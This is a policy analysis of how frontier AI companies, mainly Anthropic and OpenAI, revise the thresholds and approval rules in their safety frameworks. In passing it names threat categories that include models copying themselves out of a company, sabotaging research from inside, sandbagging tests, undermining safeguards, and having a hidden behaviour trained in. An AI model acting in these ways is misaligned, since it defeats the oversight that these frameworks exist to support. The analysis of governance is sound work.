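# Revision clauses in AI safety policies: who may change the thresholds, and what record and approval should be required

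## What a revision clause does and why it matters

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which abilities would make its models dangerous and which protective measures it will take once a model has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. All twelve policies have some form of revision clause, which is a provision for updating the policy.

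A safety framework works through its thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds in general as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". In a safety framework, a capability threshold is a level of ability, described in the framework, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or reassess the risk. Safeguards include filters against misuse and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

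METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a language model that can walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help, and that no one can steal the weights to get around the restrictions. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. It would also have to secure the weights as well as it could and, if that was not enough to prevent theft, build no further models with this ability until its security was good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, calls rules of this form "if-then commitments".

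### The dilemma

A company that can rewrite its framework at will has not restrained itself. Safeguards require money and time, a pause requires more, and the company faces these demands just when a new and capable model is ready for release. If management can raise the threshold then, the threshold binds the company only while compliance requires no sacrifice. Competition adds to the pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance regimes, points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety.

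A framework that nobody could change would also have defects, because companies write thresholds for models that do not exist yet and rely on tests that may measure the wrong thing. A company might promise extensive protection for any model that answers certain virology questions, then learn that the answers are in standard textbooks. A fixed rule would keep taking engineers away from more useful security work. It would also prevent the company from adding an unforeseen danger or lowering a threshold that it had set too high. METR warned in 2023 that the science of these evaluations was very new and that tests might constantly produce false alarms. Anthropic (2023) described its first policy as a framework that "will evolve over time".

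The revision clause largely determines how hard it is for a company to change its promise. The obstacle may be a board that can refuse, a waiting period, or the embarrassment of explaining the change in public. The clause can restrain the company if it gives someone other than management the power to refuse. A clause that only requires the company to post the new version leaves a record, which still has some force. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a public commitment to pause raises the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, even if few people expect the company to pause.

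*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares the commitments in successive versions of companies' frameworks. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting those lowers the loosened share to just under half. The exact shares call for some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently of the author. The figures also don't show whether any particular loosening was a mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve frameworks, concludes that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

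### Four ways to loosen an obligation

The most visible way for a company to loosen an obligation is to amend the framework, but it can also invoke an escape clause, a provision that lets it relax its safeguards under stated conditions, usually that a competitor has gone ahead without them. It can change the test that measures whether a model has reached the threshold. It can also make a formal finding, called a determination, that the model has not reached it.

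Suppose a framework requires the strongest protection against theft for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks. A new model solves 55, and the protection will not be ready for six months.

| Way of loosening | What the company does | Where the model then stands |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the text | Raises the threshold from 50% to 60% | Below the new threshold, at 55% |
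| Invoking an escape clause | Accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, and points to a competitor that has released a similar model without protection | Above the threshold, with the safeguard waived |
| Changing the test | Replaces ten tasks that the model solved with ten harder ones that it fails | Below the threshold, at 45% |
| Making a determination | Notes that a score of 55 out of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and finds no sufficient evidence of a crossing | Formally below the threshold |

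In each case the company releases the same model, with the same abilities and the same weak protection. It may also have a good reason. The original threshold may have been too cautious, the old tasks may have leaked into the training data, and test results do have a margin of error. The four ways differ mainly in how many people must agree and what an outsider can see afterwards.

A revision clause normally governs only the first row of the table. An escape clause has its own conditions. Tests are often not written into the framework, so a company can replace them without revising it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is an exception. It defined its thresholds as scores on named benchmarks, and its revision clause covers both raising a threshold and modifying the benchmarks. METR quotes the rule, which requires the board of directors to approve either change, with input from outside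 advisers on security and AI safety.

The wording of a threshold affects how much room a company has to judge whether a model has crossed it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A company seldom needs to amend a threshold like that, because it can decide that a model falls below it. If a model exceeds a numerical threshold, the company has to deal with the crossing openly. Such judgements already arise in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a crossing. In such cases, the outcome depends on whether doubt counts for or against release.

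If crossing a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. If amendments are strictly controlled, companies may instead loosen their judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which fewer people scrutinize.

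An escape clause leaves the original standard in the policy, so anyone can see how far the company has fallen short of it, whereas an amendment removes the standard. But as Williams and Freund observe of Anthropic's earlier policy, merely including an escape clause makes every commitment conditional in principle. They add that a company relying on one is tempted to argue that its model adds little to the risk, even when it adds a good deal. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another's, standards could fall for all of them.

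### Questions to ask of a revision clause

The same seven questions apply to any company's clause and to any law that regulates changes. The examples come from the clauses METR collected in December 2025.

- Who proposes a change? At G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, a Frontier AI Governance Board does. Its members are the general counsel and three executives responsible for AI policy and technology risk.
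- Who approves it? G42 gives this power to its executive leadership committee, so the whole decision stays within management. Magic gives it to the board of directors. The clauses of Naver, a South Korean internet company, and of the chipmaker NVIDIA announce regular updates and name nobody.
- Who is consulted, and can the company go ahead against their advice? Magic must obtain input from outside advisers. It need not follow it.
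- What counts as a material change, one important enough to trigger a duty to publish or justify it? Zhu treats a change as material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, the person responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a result. By that test, replacing "must" with "may" is material even though it is a change of one word.
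- What does the company publish, and when? It may post only the new text. It may add a changelog, which lists what changed and why, or a redline, which shows every altered word. Publication before a change takes effect gives critics a chance to speak in time, and publication afterwards only informs them.
- Does the old rule apply in the meantime? If a model scores 55% on Monday and the company raises the threshold on Friday, somebody has to know whether the company owed the safeguards during that week. The harder version of the question is whether a company may raise a threshold at all once one of its models has crossed it. G42 commits itself to an amendment in the other direction: when a model reaches a threshold, the company will define a more advanced one with stricter safeguards.
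- Who can object, and with what effect? A director can vote against a change and an employee can complain about it. Outsiders have had less to work with. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

The rules on publishing revisions matter because a company's own summary of a revision can leave out much of it. Zhu examined 392 material changes in revisions that companies had accompanied with some account of what was new. For 64% of these changes, the account did not make clear both which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to name the general kind of commitment affected. On the stricter count, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu also found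 nine files that companies had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of these had material changes, so people who downloaded what appeared to be the same framework at different times could have copies with different commitments.

### METR's proposal of 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of responsible scaling policies in September 2023, after consulting several parties about it. Its proposal had five components:

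- limits, meaning the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe;
- protections, the measures necessary to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early signs of danger;
- response, including a readiness to pause if protections could not catch up;
- accountability.

METR's summary of the components of an AI safety policy treated revision as part of accountability. Outsiders should have opportunities to criticise the policy, stakeholders should be able to verify that the company is following it, and changes should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". The summary did not specify which body should approve changes, how much notice was required, or whether anyone could block them.

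The proposal was more exact about the escape clause. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world no safer or even less safe. It therefore suggested that a developer might continue scaling in some scenarios if it believed the risks from other companies' continued scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other means of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it continued scaling, the developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits on every developer, itself included.

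METR proposed that a developer using the clause should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. The developer should also make clear that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and take responsibility for the decision to proceed. Few companies would willingly describe a product they were building in those terms, so having to make the statement would discourage them from using the clause. However, METR did not include the public among the recipients, and its proposal gave none of the three a veto.

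METR did not expect voluntary policies to contain the risks by themselves. It presented them as a first step that companies could take on their own and as practice for later rules, and wrote that they were not intended to replace regulation. It strengthened that passage in October 2023 after readers criticized it, and recorded on the page the date of the edit, the reason for it and a link to the original version. Companies recorded less information about many later revisions of the frameworks themselves.

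### The Seoul commitments

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. In the extreme, a company that could not keep a model's risk below its thresholds was not to develop or deploy the model at all.

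The accountability demands in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, were general. Companies undertook to develop and continuously review their internal governance, and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to it. For transparency, they promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They would share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, and would explain what part outsiders played, if any, in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

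In one passage, the companies said that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing, and that they would report any changes, with reasons, in public updates. They set no deadline for these updates. Elsewhere, they agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but did not specify whether they would seek that input again before changing a threshold. Each company could decide who had to approve such a change.

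## Anthropic's approval rule and its revisions up to May 2025

Anthropic's board of directors has to approve every change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic announced this rule with the policy's first version in September 2023, it said the board would first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company. The rule was still in place in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Between those two versions, however, Anthropic took some important decisions out of the policy's text, so that management could make them without asking the board.

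### The clause from 2023 to 2026

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to an "Update Process" that included board approval "following consultation with" the Trust. It promised to add any update to the public document before putting it into practice. It expected most updates to be small, such as an extra safety level or a slightly different set of tests. The clause did not specify who proposes changes.

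Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, gave that task to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out. It also introduced a changelog for differences from the previous version. Anthropic kept this clause in version 2.2 of May 2025. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the same people propose and approve changes, and the Trust still only advises.

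| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.2 (October 2024 and May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Not specified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who approves | Board | Board | Board |
| Role of the Trust | Advises the board before it approves | Advises the board | Advises the board |
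| Deadline for publishing | Before Anthropic implements the change | Before the change takes effect | On or before the day the change takes effect |
| Record of changes | A note in the document | Changelog | Changelog |

The later deadline makes little practical difference, because an hour's notice would have satisfied the older wording. None of these clauses gives outsiders a period for comment. For some revisions, Anthropic publishes more than the clause requires. As of May 2026, its updates page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but only the new text for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites.

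### The board and the Trust

Under the structure Anthropic described in 2023, the Trust elects some of the directors and can replace them, and its share of the seats was due to grow to a majority. Stockholders elect the other directors. A large enough majority of investors can amend the arrangement.

Board approval brings in people from outside day-to-day management, but it is not fully independent of management. In September 2023, two of the board's four members were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Version 2.0 then made the chief executive one of the two people who propose changes, and the clause does not require him to abstain when the board votes on them.

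The board has to consult the Trust but can act against its advice. If management wanted to raise a threshold and every trustee objected, the directors could still adopt the change the same day. The clause does not require them to answer the trustees in writing, and Anthropic does not have to publish the advice. If the Trust had a veto, the old threshold would stay in force until the trustees agreed to change it.

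The Trust's power over board seats gives it more leverage, but using it is slow. By the time the trustees have replaced a director, the amendment may be in effect and the model on sale. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that the directors the Trust chooses owe the same legal duties to stockholders as the rest of the board. Those duties make it less likely that these directors would vote as a bloc on the Trust's behalf. They would not force directors to approve every profitable change, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit.

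Version 3.4 gives the Trust the power of approval over some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of catastrophic risk, but not over amendments to the policy.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence the board and the Trust have had. In its dated notes on each version up to May 2026, Anthropic mentions no proposal that either body refused or altered. But the notes cover only adopted versions, so they wouldn't show whether the trustees had talked management out of a change beforehand.

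### What the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide

Version 1.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure that the company carried out its commitments and to send the board and the Trust a quarterly report noting any deficiencies.

Anthropic expanded the officer's role in version 2.0. Besides proposing amendments, the officer now approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and interprets its wording. The officer can also order a full assessment of a model that does not meet the usual conditions for one, or slow the training of a model just below a threshold. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify the text in its next update.

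The officer and the chief executive jointly make the most important decisions: whether a model is far enough below a capability threshold and whether the company's safeguards meet the required standard. Before going ahead, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust, but neither body has to approve the decision.

If a model scores close to a threshold, the two executives need the board's approval to raise the threshold, but only each other's agreement to find that the model is still below it. Version 2.0 does put the burden of proof on them. The company must compile a report arguing that the threshold is sufficiently far away, and if it cannot make that case, it must treat the model as having crossed it. This is stricter than a rule under which a company acts only on proof of danger, but the two executives who must meet the burden also judge whether they have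 met it.

Anthropic added some checks. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct can go to a board member. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. Under version 1.0, quarterly reports on breaches went to both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 2.0, updates on breaches went only to the board, though the Trust still received the reports on models and safeguards.

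In version 3.4 the officer still interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive still make most final decisions about risk.

### The autonomy tests of 2024

A 2024 dispute over test questions showed how hard it is to decide what counts as an amendment. In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

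To test for self-copying, Anthropic described five tasks in an appendix, each meant to take a human expert about two to eight hours. One was to write a simple program that spreads a language model across unprotected computers, and another was to train a hidden behaviour into a freely available model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five.

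The policy described these tasks inconsistently. In the main text, Anthropic defined the threshold as a 50% success rate on the tasks in the appendix, but in the appendix it called them examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change substantially. If the tasks were part of the definition, replacing them meant amending the policy, which required board approval, but if they were placeholders, Anthropic had already given itself permission to replace them.

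Another, narrower passage applied when a model triggered a test that Anthropic then judged too cautious. The company had to pause training, write new tests and put them through the Update Process before resuming. This gave the board control over the tests when Anthropic would be most tempted to loosen them. The passage did not cover replacing tests before any model had triggered one.

Anthropic then used different autonomy tasks in its 2024 evaluations without amending the policy. It disclosed this on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect. It acknowledged that the old text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", but argued that the new tasks were a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

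An outside critic had already raised a related complaint. The critic concluded from Anthropic's May 2024 evaluation report that the company was treating the 50% score as an early warning, whereas the policy made it a threshold with consequences. The critic thought that Anthropic should formally amend the policy if it wanted to do this, but accepted that the company had not broken its rules, because no model had reached the score. On 15 October the critic withdrew the complaint, writing that the policy was ambiguous and had not really made that commitment.

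The evidence therefore does not establish a breach, but version 1.0 did not make clear when Anthropic needed the board's approval to change a test. Version 2.0 resolved this in management's favour.

### Version 2.0: fewer fixed rules

Anthropic disclosed three other departures from version 1.0 on the same day. Version 1.0 required the company to test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in method, quadrupled during training. The tests were meant to warn the company while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly escaped a warning would therefore be tested again after a fourfold increase, before it had used up the sixfold buffer. Anthropic also had to test every three months, because better prompting and software tools can make a finished model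 more capable.

Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

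Anthropic began to track the missing techniques systematically. In response to the other two problems, it changed the rules in Version 2.0. It extended the three-month interval to six months and removed the buffer requirement, reasoning that the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

A three-day delay is a trivial breach, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but the delay alone would hardly justify doubling the interval. The company's better argument was that the three-month cycle had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The drawback of the longer cycle is that a model already in use can gain abilities for up to six months before a full assessment, unless its effective compute has quadrupled or the Responsible Scaling Officer orders an assessment sooner.

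The most important change for the revision clause was that version 2.0 removed the tests specified in version 1.0. Anthropic instead had to argue from any relevant evidence that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

After October 2024, the board had to vote on a change of threshold but not on a change of test, which can have the same effect. There are good reasons for this, including that directors are not experts in test design, but management both chose the evidence and decided whether it was sufficient.

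Anthropic also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". Under version 1.0, a model that reached it needed ASL-3 protection. Under version 2.0, reaching it led to further tests, and the company only aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. Anthropic said it no longer believed abilities at this level required ASL-3 protection. While loosening this obligation, version 2.0 tightened others by adding a threshold for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It also barred the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

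The revision clause in version 2.0 required a record of "any differences", but the changelog in the same document described only the most notable ones. It left out a change to Anthropic's promise in version 1.0 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. In version 2.0, the company promised only to set expectations among "internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

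*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that Version 2.0 also narrowed the policy's aim from containment to security against theft alone. Containment covers a model that copies itself out of the company as well as a thief who steals it. The review concedes that the old policy did not really deal with self-copying at ASL-3 either.

### The escape clause

The changelog for version 2.0 also failed to mention that Anthropic had widened its escape clause.

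In version 1.0, Anthropic reserved the clause for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped that actor. AI also had to be useful for doing so. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with government authorities, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

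Under the October 2024 version, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protective measures. The developer's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world, but they did not have to involve a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, and that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It no longer had to consult the authorities before acting.

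This changed the policy's principle as well as its scope. In a footnote to Version 1.0 on how to measure a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that it might lower a model's safety level if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, but that it should not count the effects of other companies' language models. Its stated aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". A year later, Anthropic could treat another company's unprotected model as a reason to lower its own protection.

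The wider clause would also be harder for outsiders to check. Governments might at least be able to see a rogue state's attempt to cause a catastrophe. The wider clause would let Anthropic act on a forecast that a competitor is about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. To support that forecast, Anthropic would need information about the competitor's unreleased model and security, most of which is private.

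Neither version specified who could invoke the clause. Both times, Anthropic placed it under the revision clause, first as a sub-point and then as a footnote, which suggests that the board would have to approve. The footnote remained in version 2.2. Anthropic has had less need for such an exception since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, because it now recommends the most demanding safeguards for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone.

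### Version 2.1: new thresholds and a dropped promise

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Version 2.1 added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

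It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher level, AI R&D-5, is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training had contributed a factor of 3. Together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

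These changes made the policy more specific, but version 2.1 also ended one of the original commitments. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level, which meant it would always know where the next limit lay before approaching it. Version 2.1 replaced this with a promise to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so the old promise created needless complexity.

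Anthropic disclosed in the policy's changelog that it had replaced the old promise with a new one. On its website, however, it described the updates as "minor" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

The omission became controversial after 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a journalist accused the company of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had called the protections "precautionary and provisional" and had not yet determined that the model had crossed the threshold. The March amendment provides a simpler defence, because the promise to define ASL-4 first had been out of force for seven weeks when the model was released.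 This answers the charge of a breach but doesn't help readers who had relied on the original promise.

### Version 2.2: the insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out how well the company must protect a model's weights from theft. The footnote dealt with theft by insiders.

| | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
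|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promised to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of a basic insider | None | Someone without persistent or temporary access to systems that process model weights |
| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Someone who has persistent access to those systems, or can request temporary access |

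The new definition of "sophisticated" depends on access, not skill or foreign backing. An ordinary engineer who is allowed to request an hour on the relevant systems counts as a sophisticated insider. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the groups the standard protects against, but after the amendment that category no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who can request access but does not currently have it fits both. Under the policy's rule on ambiguities, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide which applies.

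Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the biological and chemical threats at this level involve large numbers of people using a model without its protective filters. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the filters on many kinds of request, than through theft. Anthropic also argued that the few employees who might be capable of stealing the weights would not significantly affect the risk. For AI research, it said the main danger at the lower threshold was that a model might sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require theft.

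The argument is partly persuasive, since a company with limited security staff should concentrate on the most likely route to harm. It is less persuasive when an insider publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them has an unfiltered model and needs no jailbreak, so one theft can lead to the large number of users that Anthropic was worried about. In version 1.0, Anthropic had written that a stolen ASL-3 model would carry "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse", and its planned ASL-3 measures had included stronger programmes against insider threats.

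Anthropic may still have defences against these employees even though the standard excludes them. In October 2024 it described plans, which it called non-binding, to require several people to authorize access to the weights and to grant that access only temporarily. After the amendment, the company could drop such measures against insiders with access and still meet that part of its standard.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, wrote the day after the release that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. He welcomed the protections but thought a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it. He also doubted the change was as small as Anthropic suggested, because the public did not know how many employees could get access or which systems the definition covered.

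The standard mattered for this release even though Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy also requires the higher standard when the company has not yet established that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. If Anthropic had been unable to meet the security standard, it would have had to find temporary measures that were just as protective or, failing that, delete the model's weights. It would also have had to pause the training of any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 until it met the standard.

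Anthropic's changelog does not state whether the company's security would have satisfied the old footnote. The amendment removed either a requirement the company already met or an obstacle to the release, and an outsider would most need to know which. Companies may well discover which parts of a standard are misguided only when they try to comply with it, so a late correction is not proof of bad faith, even if it comes when a lower standard is worth most to the company.

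The revision clause did little to settle the question. It required the board's approval and the Trust's advice for this footnote, as for any other amendment, but it did not require Anthropic to publish either body's reasoning. It set no waiting period and did not prevent a new rule from applying to a model that was about to be released. Anthropic published the old and new wording and a substantive reason, which is more than many companies have done for similar changes. It also called the revision "minor" on its website, although by Zhu's test any change in the scope of a commitment is material.

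The dispute over the footnote's meaning continued in a later online discussion, where another critic argued that most readers would take "sophisticated insiders" to mean perhaps 50 to 100 people, whereas Anthropic's definition might cover 2,000 to 3,000. An Anthropic employee replied that the danger at this level came mainly from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that the threat called for security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. The employee promised to push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy, and had come to doubt that a policy should contain this much detail.

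## OpenAI's framework: management decides and a board committee oversees

OpenAI's chief executive can change the safety framework without a board vote. An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Anthropic, by contrast, requires its board's consent before an amendment takes effect.

### The chain of authority

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, divides authority among three parties. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, reviews the test results and planned safeguards for each model the framework covers. It judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. The group also approves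 OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the thresholds.

"OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes final decisions within the group. A member who has opposed the chief executive therefore needs Leadership's approval to serve a second year.

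The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, can review these decisions and require reports from management. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's trustees have less power over an amendment. But OpenAI's directors need to learn of a changed threshold before the company releases a model under it, because restoring the old one is much harder afterward.

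Employees have a small part in this system. They can report suspected violations, and they can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. The summary gives them some chance of noticing when management has overruled its advisers.

### Changing the framework

Neither version of the framework has a separate procedure for approving amendments. A proposed change goes through the same process as a proposal to release a model, so the chief executive can either accept the risk of a release or change the rule blocking it. The first version, which OpenAI (2023) published as a "beta" that December, was more specific than the second about what a proposal had to contain and who would see it.

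| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The Preparedness team or any other team | Not specified |
| Contents of the proposal | New wording, with a summary of the evidence for and against | Not specified |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the proposal and forwards it with possible next steps and reasons | Reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive or a designated person |
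| What the board sees | The proposal, when management receives it | Visibility into processes, and reports on request |
| What the board can do | Reverse the decision | Reverse the decision |
| Regular review of the framework | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Duty to publish a change | None | None |

Under the 2023 procedure, a director would have received the arguments against an amendment at the same time as the chief executive. OpenAI also promised then that the board would receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask", and that management would consult the board when appointing the advisory group. The 2025 text omits all three provisions. Its changelog has an entry on clarifying governance, but it mentions none of them.

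The framework adds a yearly review, though OpenAI can satisfy it by rereading the framework without changing it. OpenAI promised in Seoul to report changes and give its reasons, but it did not make that promise a rule of the framework with a deadline or a required form.

The 2023 version also gave a Preparedness team the job of checking the risk levels, suggesting updates to them and sending a monthly report to the advisory group, management and the board. The 2025 version assigns no task to that team by name. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report were correct, disbanding the team would not have violated the framework in force at the time.

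### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The first version tracked four categories of risk on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI later reduced the scale to two thresholds: High, for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and Critical, for capabilities that open new routes to it. OpenAI also divided the categories into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which it is still studying and which so far have only a list of potential responses.

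| December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical: Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological: Research Category |
| Persuasion | Removed |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: Research Categories |
| No separate category | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and undermining safeguards: Research Categories |

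OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI also wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

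OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers required society-wide solutions. The company said it would address these dangers through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached the medium level for persuasion. In the 2023 text, medium meant producing writing about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece.

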